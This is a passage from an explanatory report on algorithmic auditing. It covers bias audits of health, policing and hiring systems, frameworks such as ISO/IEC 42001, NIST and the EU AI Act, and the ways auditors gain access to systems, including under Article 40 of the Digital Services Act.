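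The study's most quoted figure is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. It comes from a simulation in which the researchers swapped healthier white patients above the cut-off for sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) presents the figure as the effect of replacing cost with a closer measure of need, which isn't quite right. A real model has to predict who will be sick, and the one trained to do so reached a Black share of 26.7%.

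Including doctors' enrollment decisions in the audit would not have changed its conclusion much. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random within each band of the score would have given 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Picking those with the most predicted chronic conditions in each band would have given 26.9%. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own national data and worked with the researchers on a score that combined health and cost. The new score reduced the excess illness among Black patients, relative to White patients with the same score, by 84%.

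### Two audits with wider boundaries

Radiya-Dixit (2022), in *A Sociotechnical Audit*, drew the boundary around the police force as well as its software. The audit covers facial recognition in England and Wales, where police compare people's faces with a watchlist. Its yes-or-no questions fall into four sections: legal standards, technical reliability, human decision-making, and expertise and oversight. Radiya-Dixit applied them to three trials, and Radiya-Dixit and Neff (2023) later published the work as a conference paper. All three trials failed:

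- **South Wales Police, live cameras, 2017 to 2019.** The force used the cameras at a peaceful protest, and the available minutes showed no independent expert in human rights or data protection on its ethics body.
- **Metropolitan Police, live cameras, 2016 to 2019.** The force did not publish a test for racial or gender bias before the trial, or demographic data on the resulting arrests.
- **South Wales Police, mobile phone app, 2021 to 2022.** Like the other two, this trial had no clear means of redress for people it harmed.

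Radiya-Dixit also shows how a technical criterion can make a system look better than it is. Suppose cameras scan 10,000 people and produce ten matches, seven of them wrong. Police often report the false positive rate, which here is 7 out of 10,000, or 0.07%. But only three of the ten matches are correct, a precision of 30%. Most people in a crowd are not on any watchlist, so scanning a bigger crowd can lower the false positive rate without making a match any more likely to be correct.

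The audit relies on public information, so a police force that tested for bias and kept the results secret gets the same mark as one that never tested. That is reasonable for judging transparency but less so for judging the technology. Radiya-Dixit also revised the questions after trying them on the same three cases, so those cases are not an independent test of the checklist.

Lam, Pandit and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Audits*, widened the boundary of an audit to include the people who see targeted advertising. They built a browser extension and recruited paid volunteers, 244 of whom completed the study. In the first week, the extension recorded the ads each person received. In the second, it replaced those ads with ads meant for a randomly chosen partner. This swap let the researchers study how people respond without targeting, whereas collecting ads alone would only have let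 them describe the targeting.

Average interest in the ads fell from 3.89 to 2.74 on a seven-point scale, so targeting made a difference, although even the targeted ads scored slightly below the neutral point of 4. After a week of seeing their partner's ads, however, participants rated that kind of ad about 17% more interesting than before. Lam and colleagues suggest that some of targeting's apparent success comes from repetition.

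The 17% is weaker evidence than the initial drop. It comes from a follow-up analysis, and the main statistical model showed no significant change in interest between the two surveys across all the ads combined. Everyone had their ads swapped in the second week, so no comparison group could show whether answering the same kind of survey twice changed people's ratings. The method also has ethical limits. Lam and colleagues point out that ProPublica could not have experimented on judges by giving them different risk scores for real defendants.

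### Who should set metrics and thresholds

Lawmakers and regulators have the best claim to set criteria that apply to everyone, and common metrics make audits easier to compare, but lawmakers and regulators can still choose bad criteria. Many hiring tools give a score from 0 to 100 instead of a yes or no, and New York City's regulators had to decide how auditors should compare these scores under Local Law 144. They first proposed comparing each group's average score, then switched to the share of each group that scores above the median for all candidates.

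*Local Law 144: A Critical Analysis of Regression Metrics* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) shows that both versions can miss large differences. For example, two equally large groups might have scores that follow bell curves centred on 50, with standard deviations of 8 and 12. The averages are equal and half of each group scores above the median, so both versions give a perfect ratio of 1. But if the employer interviews only people who score above 62, it selects about 7% of the first group and 16% of the second, a ratio of 0.42.

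Filippi and colleagues, who work at the AI auditing company Holistic AI, found the same problem in data on 77,460 candidates from a recruitment company that used a cut-off of 50. They checked ten models for both gender and ethnicity, and in three of the 20 comparisons the median method missed a ratio below 0.8 at the company's cut-off. They propose metrics that cover every possible cut-off. If the auditor knows which cut-off the employer uses, calculating the ratio at that cut-off seems simpler.

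Auditors are better placed than lawmakers to adapt a method to a particular system. Galdón-Clavell wants regulators to let organisations justify their own methods and benchmarks instead of following a fixed procedure. This would suit unusual systems, but it would also make it easier for auditees to pick a test they expect to pass. Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that a provider should not be able to define the benchmark, select the evidence and decide what counts as success without outside scrutiny. The auditee still has to explain what the system is for, because nobody else can do so reliably.

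Affected people often know about harms that others overlook. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) notes that audit studies of discrimination grew out of work in which researchers and communities often collaborated, and reports scholars' concerns that the field has since moved away from those origins.

Radiya-Dixit used a fairly simple participatory method. She drafted questions from government guidance and published research, discussed them with 35 people from police organisations, government, universities and civil society, then added, removed and rewrote questions in response. The consultation changed the criteria, but there is no evidence that it improved them, because nobody tested whether the new version found more problems than the old one. Radiya-Dixit also kept the final say, and the groups listed do not specifically include people whom police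 had stopped after a false match.

Group deliberation could give participants more influence. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) describes uses of police AI with their claimed benefits and possible harms. Its case on live facial recognition covers error rates and also where police put the cameras, which a purely technical audit would probably leave out. Camera placement can burden some communities more than others even if the software is equally accurate for everyone.

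A sensible approach is for lawmakers to set a minimum list of metrics, affected people to help decide which harms and errors matter most, and the auditor to choose the technical methods. Thresholds are harder to set, because a stricter limit on one kind of error often increases another, and the people affected may disagree about which is worse. Whoever sets the thresholds should do so before seeing the results.

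### When the system should not exist

Some critics object to auditing itself, arguing that an audit that tests only for equal treatment falls into the solutionism trap and that a good result can make a bad policy look respectable. Ragnedda and Ruiu call this "bias laundering", in which officials make a political choice, developers turn it into a technical target, and an auditor then certifies that the system meets it.

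Fixing the faults an audit finds can make matters worse. Radiya-Dixit warns that more accurate facial recognition could make mass surveillance more effective, and notes that more than 200 civil society organisations want to ban the technology in public spaces. In a 2020 *Nature* article, reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus argue that a more accurate predictive policing model would leave many of the ethical problems in place and could hide faults in the way police work.

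The usual reply is that the criteria can include whether to use the system at all. The risk framework from the US standards agency NIST calls for a decision on whether to go ahead, and UNESCO's ethical impact assessment covers whether adopting AI is justified. Ragnedda and Ruiu would have auditors ask who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits, who bears its errors, who can contest its decisions, and what would happen without automation. Radiya-Dixit is more cautious, treating the police audit as a minimum standard and stating that a good score neither approves a deployment nor justifies lifting a ban.

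This reply only partly answers the objection. An auditor can usefully report that an agency never considered a non-AI alternative, or that a system serves no stated purpose. But whether police should scan crowds at all is a political question, and Ragnedda and Ruiu agree that auditors should not replace legislators or courts. Timing is also a problem because many audits begin after an organisation has bought the system and started using it. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, but the force's trial of the technology had already ended, and scholars cited by Radiya-Dixit think the ruling left police considerable scope to continue with minor changes.

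## Audit frameworks and standards

An audit that begins after a system is purchased cannot stop a bad system from being built. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) therefore proposes an internal audit that a company carries out during development, while it can still cancel the product.

A hypothetical hiring tool illustrates the procedure. A software company is about to launch a program that scores CVs from 0 to 100 and marks those above 60 as "recommended". Recruiters see the candidates in order of score, 20 to a page.

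### An internal audit before launch

The audit has five stages, each of which produces documents. Raji and colleagues describe the process as "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical".

In the *scoping* stage, the auditors work out what the tool is for and whom it could hurt, with little examination of the software. The product team gives them its requirements document and a statement of the principles it has promised to follow. The auditors then write an ethical review of the intended use, with help from independent experts and marginalised groups, and a social impact assessment that rates how severe each harm could be. For the CV tool, one harm listed might be that parents with career gaps never get an interview.

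In the *mapping* stage, the auditors find out who built which part and why. They map the people involved, review the design history and write up interviews with staff. They also start a failure modes and effects analysis, a method from safety engineering that lists the ways a design could fail and what would happen in each case. Suppose an interface designer mentions that recruiters in a trial rarely opened the second page of candidates. The auditors would add this to the analysis, because the tool has in effect rejected the candidate ranked 21st, whatever their score.

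In *artifact collection*, auditors gather the documents that the developers should already have and use a checklist to find what is missing. The most useful documents are the *model card*, which describes how the developers built the model, what they intended it for and how it performs for different groups, and the *datasheet*, which describes where the data came from. If a document doesn't exist, auditors can sometimes make the product team write it.

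The failure analysis then guides the *testing* stage. The auditors might submit pairs of CVs that differ only in a two-year career gap, and record the results. They might also run the tool on past applications from 500 men and 500 women for five vacancies:

| Outcome counted as favourable | Men | Women | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked "recommended" | 250 (50%) | 225 (45%) | 0.90 |
| Shown on the first page | 60 (12%) | 40 (8%) | 0.67 |

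The tool meets the four-fifths benchmark on the first measure but not on the second, which is the one that matters if recruiters stop at the first page. Only the second gap would be statistically significant in a standard test. The auditors chart each risk by its combined likelihood and severity, and this risk would rank high.

In the *reflection* stage, the auditors compare the results with the company's principles and agree on a mitigation plan with the engineers, who might change the page design or retrain the model. The auditors collect everything in a design history file and write a summary report, and the company's leaders decide whether to launch.

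The procedure would probably catch the first-page problem, because the auditors can talk to the designer. But the auditors judge the tool against principles the company wrote for itself, and Raji and colleagues don't specify how close to equal the results must be. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the company, and nothing in the framework prevents managers from launching the tool despite the audit's findings.

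The paper also offers little evidence that the method works. Eight of its nine authors worked at Google, so they knew how product teams operate, but they illustrated the framework with two imaginary clients, one of which wanted a smile detector for photo booths. They did not test whether the framework finds more problems than a company's usual checks.

### An external audit against fixed criteria

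Local Law 144 requires an independent audit before a New York employer can use the CV tool. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) describe one way to do this, the *criterion audit*. (This is a different Lam from the one whose team swapped people's adverts.) They model it on financial auditing, where a company prepares its own accounts and an outside auditor checks them against accepted standards. In a criterion audit, the software company tests its own tool and the auditor checks its claims against public criteria.

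Lam and colleagues wrote 14 main criteria for Local Law 144. Eight cover the statistics, including how the company defined a favourable outcome and whether it disclosed the impact ratios. Three require the company to put someone in charge of bias risks, with defined duties that the person carries out. The last three require a proper risk assessment. The law requires only the statistics, but Lam and colleagues doubt that a company can analyse bias reliably if nobody there is responsible for it and nobody has thought about how it might arise.

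The audit of the CV tool would go like this:

1. The auditor learns how the tool works from a questionnaire or interviews.
2. The company submits evidence for each criterion, and the auditor forms a first opinion.
3. The auditor checks whether the evidence is true, for example by watching staff repeat a calculation.
4. The auditor publishes a report with the result for each criterion, an overall outcome and a formal opinion. The company may correct factual errors beforehand.
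5. The tool receives a certificate stating whether it passed or failed.

Suppose the company submits only the ratio of 0.90 for "recommended" candidates. Its internal auditors have recorded the first-page problem in the risk assessment, so the external auditor reads this and asks why the company didn't count first-page places. Lam and colleagues discuss a nearly identical case, and want the person who reviews the risk assessment to alert the person who reviews the statistics. If the internal auditors had never spoken to the designer, the external auditor could easily have accepted the ratio of 0.90.

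An auditor could avoid this dependence by testing the tool directly. Lam and colleagues allow this and concede that it may protect better against rubber-stamping, but they prefer that auditors verify the company's own tests. They argue that verification is cheaper for companies with many systems, and that auditors who run the tests themselves end up judging their own work. The second reason seems fairly weak, because another auditor could review the first one's tests, whereas it is much harder to review a test that the company never ran.

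A pass is also easy to misread. None of the 14 main criteria sets a minimum impact ratio, so a company that correctly calculates a ratio of 0.67, discloses it and documents the risk could presumably pass. Lam and colleagues blame much of this on the law, which sets no minimum either. They want something like the four standard opinions in financial auditing, each with an agreed meaning.

Their framework also assumes that auditors are trained and accredited, and they admit that training is still mostly on the job. In the meantime, companies can shop around for a lenient auditor. All the authors work for BABL AI, a firm that has used this method for paid audits since 2022, so they have a commercial interest in its adoption. They disclose this interest and are frank about the method's weaknesses.

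### Certifying the organisation

A third approach is to examine how an organisation manages all of its AI, without judging any particular system. The main international standard for this is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. An organisation that follows it must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess and treat risks, and consider how its systems could affect individuals and society. It must also correct any failure to follow the standard, run internal audits and have senior managers review the results. An annex lists controls on matters such as data quality and suppliers, and the organisation must justify leaving any out.

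An outside body can certify that an organisation meets ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for these certifying bodies. The organisation chooses which of its activities the certificate covers, so a buyer should check that it covers the product they want.

**Certifying a management process does not certify a system's outcomes.** The company behind the CV tool could assess the first-page risk on schedule, record the ratio of 0.67, decide under its own risk policy that the gap is acceptable, and keep its certificate. The certifier would have checked that the company had a procedure for making the decision and followed it, so an applicant would learn almost nothing from the certificate about whether the tool treats women fairly. Certification is still useful, because a company with good records is much easier to audit and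 more likely to notice problems.

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework also dates from 2023. It is voluntary and has no official certificate. It groups its advice under four functions:

- *Govern* covers policies, responsibilities and culture.
- *Map* covers the system's purpose, setting and possible harms.
- *Measure* covers testing and tracking the risks.
- *Manage* covers deciding which risks to deal with and whether to go ahead.

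For the CV tool, mapping should identify how recruiters use the pages, and measuring should quantify that use. The framework lets each organisation decide how much risk is acceptable. In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) observe that it covers much more than fairness, including safety, security and privacy, but gives fairly broad guidance on specific evaluation techniques. One auditor they interviewed, who worked at a large technology company, thought a built-in framework like NIST's could help organisations that don't know where to start.

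The national audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom wrote *Auditing machine learning algorithms*, first published in 2020, as a guide for public auditors examining government agencies. It covers project management, data, model development and the model in use, and lists risks to look for and questions to put to staff. If a public employment service bought the CV tool, an audit office could use the guide to ask who approved the purchase, what the tool was supposed to improve and whether anyone had checked that it did. Such an audit comes closer to examining a real system than ISO certification does. The guide has no legal force, so the auditors' powers come from national law.

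### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is binding and sorts systems into four classes. It bans some uses, such as social scoring, and since 2 December 2026 has also banned systems designed to produce realistic intimate images of people without their consent. High-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. Chatbots and some other systems have transparency requirements, such as telling people that they are dealing with AI. The remaining systems, such as spam filters, face few or no requirements. The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, including those behind most chatbots.

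A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes hiring, education, welfare benefits, policing and biometrics. A provider (the Act's term for a vendor or developer) can exempt a listed system if it documents why the system poses no significant risk. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, so the CV tool would almost certainly be high-risk.

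Before selling a high-risk system in the EU, the provider must complete a *conformity assessment*, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most listed uses, the provider may do this itself. The dates below come from the official text of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July:

| High-risk system | Who carries out the assessment | Rules apply from |
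|---|---|---|
| Hiring, education, welfare, policing and other listed uses, except biometrics | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Listed biometric systems | The provider, if it fully applies approved standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | Whoever the product's own law requires, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

A notified body is an independent organisation that a national authority has approved for this work. If a product falls into both categories, the provider follows the procedure in the product's own law.

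No outsider therefore has to examine the CV tool before it goes on sale. The company checks its quality management system and technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and confirms that its development process and monitoring plan match the documentation. It then signs a declaration and adds the CE mark. Regulators can inspect the tool later. The Act requires providers to look for and reduce harmful bias in their data, but it sets no minimum impact ratio.

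Unlike New York's audit, this assessment is the vendor's responsibility, and the vendor carries it out before knowing who will buy the tool or how many pages the buyer's recruiters will read.

The approved standards in the table are *harmonised standards*, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. A provider that follows them is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard in October 2026, when the rest were still in development. That standard covers quality management in organisations that provide AI, so providers still had no harmonised standard for measuring a system's accuracy or bias.

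The European Union gave the late standards as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amended Act also has a large exception for older systems. If the company sells its first copy of the CV tool before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling new copies after that date without meeting the high-risk requirements, unless it significantly changes the design. This gives companies a reason to launch early and then leave the design unchanged. The exception is narrower for systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and users must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

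### How the frameworks compare

| Framework | Who picks the target? | What access is guaranteed? | Who may audit? | What must follow a bad result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal audit of Raji and colleagues | The company | None by right, though employees usually get the most | The company's own audit team | A plan to fix the problem, but managers may still launch |
| Criterion audit of Lam and colleagues | A law, or the company that wants the audit | Evidence the company submits, plus interviews and further documents on request | An independent, trained and accredited auditor | Publication of the result |
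| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation, by setting the certificate's scope | What the certifier needs within that scope | A certification body | Correction of any breach of the standard, or no certificate |
| NIST framework | The organisation | None | Anyone, including its own staff | Nothing |
| Audit offices' guide | The audit office | None beyond the office's powers in national law | Public auditors | Nothing under the guide itself |
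| EU AI Act, self-assessment | The Act's list, which the provider applies to its own product | Everything the provider has | The provider | No lawful sale until the system complies |
| EU AI Act, notified body | The Act's list and product laws | Documents and, where necessary, data and the model | An approved independent body | No certificate, so no lawful sale |

Audit frameworks for hiring tools rarely combine an independent auditor with serious consequences for failure. The AI Act can keep a failing tool off the market, but the tool's provider decides whether it passes. The criterion audit uses an outside auditor, who can do little more than publish a bad result. A notified body is independent and can withhold a certificate, but the Act doesn't require one for hiring tools.

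None of the voluntary frameworks forces a reluctant company to audit its riskiest system. Raji and colleagues explicitly leave the choice of target out of their procedure, so a company could audit the smile detector thoroughly and never audit the CV tool.

### Which stages have tools

Auditors also need software, templates and data to carry out these procedures. Ojewale and colleagues catalogued 390 audit tools, a term they used broadly enough to include checklists and statements of principles, and interviewed 35 practitioners. They sorted the tools by stage:

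| Stage | Tools |
|---|---|
| Finding harms and systems to audit | 43 |
| Choosing and managing standards | 184 |
| Getting access through the system's operator | 12 |
| Collecting data independently | 42 |
| Analysing performance, including fairness | 116 |
| Communicating the results | 2 |
| Campaigning for change | 13 |

The numbers add up to 412, so some tools must count towards more than one stage. The paper's summary table gives slightly higher figures for most stages, but the pattern is the same. An auditor can choose from plenty of software to calculate an impact ratio for the CV tool, but has much less help with finding the CV tool or getting anyone to act on the result.

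The large number of tools for standards is a little misleading because it includes 75 statements of principles and similar documents, and only six methods for setting standards together with affected people. Several interviewees found the available standards too vague, too focused on fairness or hard to turn into measurements. Ojewale and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 152 audit practitioners, in which 62% used existing tools but only 7% followed a standardised framework for the whole audit. That survey came before ISO/IEC 42001 and the criterion audit, so the 7% figure may have risen since.

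Companies built three-quarters of the tools for getting access through a system's operator, but only 19% of the tools for collecting data independently. Most of the tools for independent collection came from non-profits, universities and governments, whose auditors often have to work without the audited company's help.

A low count of tools doesn't always mean an unmet need. Auditors can communicate their results with a word processor and a few charts, so two specialised tools for this may be nearly enough. The researchers also searched in English, stopped adding tools in September 2023 and found their interviewees largely through professional contacts in North America and Europe. But the interviews support the main finding, since many practitioners had adapted existing tools or built their own. Even the incident databases that help auditors find targets mostly record harm after it has happened,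 often from second-hand reports.

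## How auditors obtain access

Auditors can gain access to a system in four ways. The company can agree to provide it, a law can require the company to provide it, records requests and lawsuits can uncover documents, or the auditors can collect evidence from outside the company. Each route can yield anything from a few outputs to the model itself, and many audits combine two or three.

### Access by agreement

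The auditor and the company usually start by signing a contract. It lists the data, software and staff the auditor may have access to, what must stay confidential and who may publish the results. The company then prepares the data or opens an account for the auditor, and normally checks the draft report for confidential material.

An agreement can let auditors do things that no outsider could, such as change a live system. For the 2020 US election, Meta let academics experiment on Facebook and Instagram users who had consented. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues, 2023) describes one experiment, on 23,391 Facebook users and 21,373 Instagram users. For three months, a randomly chosen group saw posts in chronological order, while the rest kept the usual algorithmic ranking. People with the chronological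 feed spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes did not change significantly.

Meta still controlled the system during the experiment. In a 2024 letter to *Science*, Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Meta had introduced emergency measures around the election that reduced untrustworthy news in the ordinary feed. The study may therefore have compared the time-ordered feed with an algorithm that showed less untrustworthy news than usual. Michael Wagner, the project's outside academic observer, thought the research was sound but called the arrangement "independence by permission".

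The main weakness of this route is that it requires the company's permission, and a company that expects bad results has little reason to give it. The same weakness applies to the access that AI laboratories negotiate with outside evaluators.

### Access compelled by law

A national audit office can audit an agency without its permission, and the agency has a legal duty to cooperate. The office requests the documents and data it wants, interviews staff and checks their answers.

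The Netherlands Court of Audit used such powers for *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022). It checked each algorithm against requirements on governance, data and models, privacy, IT security and ethics. Three of the nine met all the basic requirements. The other six included the police's system for predicting where and when crime would occur, which the police had not checked for bias.

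The auditors did not choose the nine algorithms at random, so their results do not show that two-thirds of Dutch government algorithms fail. The office's powers are also mostly limited to public bodies. Other regulators can inspect private companies. Italy's data protection authority inspected the systems that the delivery firm Foodinho used to rate about 19,000 riders and assign them work, and fined the firm €2.6 million in 2021. But officials must decide to use this power, and researchers and riders cannot use it themselves.

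### Records requests and lawsuits

Journalists often use public-records requests because anyone can file one. The requester asks an agency for contracts, manuals, code or data, and the agency releases them, blacks out parts or refuses. The requester can then appeal. An agency can answer a vague request for "the algorithm" with a brochure, so it helps to ask for specific files.

Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom based in the Netherlands, used this method on welfare-fraud systems in several European countries. It had the most success in Rotterdam, which used a machine-learning model from 2017 to 2021 to decide which of its roughly 30,000 benefit recipients to investigate. Lighthouse obtained the model and its training data, and published the results with *WIRED* in *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023).

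The model's 315 inputs included age, gender and language skills, but also the length of a person's last romantic relationship and a caseworker's opinion of the person's ability to influence others. The city had trained the model on 12,707 past investigations. Because the reporters had the actual model, they could change one characteristic at a time and see how the score changed. Being a woman, being young, having children and speaking poor Dutch all tended to raise it.

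This is far stronger evidence than a list of inputs, because a listed input can have almost no effect. But the 12,707 people had all already been investigated by the city and may not resemble everyone on benefits, so the reporters could measure how the model treated a given person more reliably than how many people of each kind it flagged.

Rotterdam was also exceptional. Most agencies release much less, and records laws rarely apply directly to private vendors.

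A lawsuit can go further because a court can order the other side to hand over evidence. The Houston school district used software from the company SAS to score teachers on their pupils' test results, and could dismiss those with low scores. The teachers' union sued. Its expert examined the system under confidentiality terms but could not reproduce the scores without the company's code and formulas. In 2017 a federal judge let part of the case go to trial, because the teachers had no meaningful way to check scores that could get them dismissed. The district settled that year, so no trial tested whether the scores were accurate.

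Lawsuits have limits as audits because the parties want to win or settle, confidentiality orders can keep the evidence from the public, and only someone with a legal claim can sue.

### Collecting evidence from outside

Auditors who get no cooperation can open test accounts, scrape web pages (that is, copy them automatically) or ask users to donate their data.

In *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski, Bogen and colleagues audited Facebook's advertising system as customers, buying job ads with the same target audience and budget and tracking whom Facebook showed them to. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male and 72% white for lumber industry jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for jobs at taxi companies.

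One explanation was that the system had learned from users' clicks who liked which ad. To test this, the researchers ran ads with stereotypically male or female pictures that were almost transparent. People saw a blank white square, but software could still read the picture. The audiences were skewed in much the same way as with visible pictures, so Facebook's automated reading of the image must have caused at least part of the skew.

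The researchers could not see how Facebook weighed the picture against other factors, or whether the skew changed who got a job. Outside audits can generally show that a system behaves differently for two groups, but often cannot show why.

Data donation lets auditors see what real users experience, which test accounts can only imitate. For *YouTube Regrets* (2021), Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, recruited 37,380 volunteers and gave them a browser extension for reporting videos they wished they hadn't watched. They reported 3,362 videos, 71% of which YouTube had recommended. This figure doesn't measure how often YouTube recommends bad videos, because the volunteers chose to take part and reported only what bothered them.

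Platforms have also removed some of the easier ways to get data. Twitter (now X) ended free data access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a popular tool for tracking public posts, in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

### Article 40 of the Digital Services Act

The EU's answer is a legal right for researchers to get data from the biggest platforms and search engines. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act has two routes, which Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* explains. (Coimisiún na Meán is the Irish media regulator, and it matters here because most of the big platforms have their EU base in Ireland.)

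For *public* data, such as public posts, researchers apply directly to the platform. They need not work at a university, so non-profit groups can qualify. For *non-public* data, they must first get approval from a Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator for the Act. Each applicant for non-public data must:

- belong to a research organisation, usually a university or non-profit institute
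- be independent of commercial interests
- disclose the project's funding
- be able to keep the data secure and confidential
- show that the data and time frame are necessary and proportionate
- study systemic risks in the EU, or measures to reduce them
- promise to publish the results free of charge

Systemic risks include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health or minors. A study of whether a platform shows job ads mainly to men could qualify, since discrimination affects a fundamental right. Article 40 does not cover small platforms, so a study of a small recruitment website would not qualify.

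*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), known as the delegated act, sets out the details. Researchers can request data on what individual users saw and clicked on, how a platform personalises recommendations and targets ads, what it removes, and what its own experiments on new features found. Platforms must publish catalogues of their data, but researchers may also request data not listed in them.

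The procedure goes like this:

1. The researchers apply through an online portal, either to the coordinator in the platform's home country or to the one in their own.
2. The home-country coordinator decides within 80 working days, though it can extend this if it gives reasons.
3. If it approves, it sends the platform a "reasoned request" that sets out the data, the deadline and the method of access.
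4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes.
5. The coordinator has another 15 days to decide on the changes. If the platform disagrees, it can ask for mediation at its own expense, but the coordinator can decline to take part.

At step 4, the platform can object only on the grounds that it doesn't have the data or that access would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, especially trade secrets. Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA* reproduces these grounds from the law. A platform that objects must also propose an alternative. Under the delegated act, commercial considerations are a reason to change how researchers get the data, but do not automatically justify a refusal.

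If everyone used all the time allowed, including for mediation, the procedure would take 145 working days plus 30 calendar days, or about eight months, not counting extensions or lawsuits. According to Mondaq, a platform may also be able to challenge a reasoned request through the appeal routes in Irish broadcasting law.

### How the first requests fared

*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes an application that a team from two Dutch universities submitted on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. The team wanted to study paid political content on TikTok around Romania's 2024 presidential election. It asked for public posts that were hard to retrieve and for internal material such as reported content and moderation guidelines.

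The Irish regulator rejected the application on 19 February 2026 because it failed five of the seven criteria. The team hadn't justified the data it wanted, shown that it could keep the data secure, explained clearly enough what it would publish, or proved its independence from commercial interests. It also hadn't proved that its members worked at universities, partly because it had submitted documents in a language that wasn't official in Ireland.

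Goanta and Iamnitchi admit that they wrote something like a grant application, when the regulator needed a legal file that could survive a challenge in court. They also applied before the regulators had published much guidance. But two of the team had taken part in a pilot project on this procedure, so a less experienced group would probably have found it even harder. The application failed before the regulator could send TikTok a request, so TikTok never had to give a reason for refusing.

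Other applicants had not got much further. Researchers had submitted 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Brandstätter (2026), in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, reported at the time that no researcher had yet obtained data. In September, Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, said in a conference talk that coordinators had still not approved any application for non-public data, nearly 11 months after the portal opened, according to notes by Bruns (2026) in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*.

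Some of the delay is normal for a new procedure, and regulators have reason to be careful with people's private data. But the burden on researchers is heavy. According to Bruns's notes, they need a separate application for each platform, and the platforms' data catalogues are so superficial that applicants have to guess what data exists. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) reports that researchers often need data to win a grant, but need a grant to pay for the legal work of getting data.

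The public-data route is quicker in principle, but each platform runs its own application process. According to *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026), researchers report unexplained rejections and delays of weeks or months. Even after approval, the data can differ from what ordinary users see, because the platform decides which types of posts and accounts to include. An auditor who treats this data as complete could miss posts relevant to the audit.

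### The case against X

National coordinators vet researchers, but the European Commission enforces Article 40 against the platforms. It can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Digital Services Act. *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* (Bekavac and Palmieri, 2026) attributes €40 million of this to failures to give researchers proper access to public data. X had defined eligible researchers too narrowly, handled applications badly and limited how much data researchers could retrieve. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen) reports that X's terms of service also banned researchers from scraping public information. The rest of the fine was for X's blue checkmarks and its advertising archive.

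In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to fix its advertising archive and researcher access, calling it "an important step" (*Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). X has until January 2027 to carry it out. The plan includes free data for researchers, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. But the Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national coordinators, had found the plan inadequate overall (MLex, *X's action plan to remedy DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission*, 2026).

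X is also asking the EU's General Court to annul the fine. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department applied in September to support X, accusing the Commission of overreach. The Commission replied that it had plenty of evidence.

The researcher-access part of the case concerns only public data. No platform has yet had to choose between handing over non-public data and paying a fine, so nobody knows how well Article 40's stronger provision, which covers such data, will work.

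### What regulators can inspect under the AI Act

For high-risk AI systems, such as hiring tools, the EU AI Act lets a national authority demand the provider's documentation and the data it used to train and test the system, if necessary through a remote connection. The authority can also demand the source code, but only if it needs the code to check compliance and has found other tests and documents insufficient. Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can also obtain documentation, and can ask for a technical test if the documents don't settle whether someone's rights were violated.

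The Commission can evaluate general-purpose models and appoint independent experts to help. All officials and experts involved must protect trade secrets. The rules for high-risk hiring and welfare systems don't apply until December 2027, so regulators cannot yet use the Act to check whether those systems comply.

The Act gives outside researchers no comparable access. A university team that suspects that a hiring tool discriminates, for example, cannot demand the test data. The Act follows the model of EU product-safety law, in which manufacturers answer to an authority. Members of the public can look up many high-risk systems in an EU database and complain to a regulator, and people affected by certain decisions can ask for an explanation.

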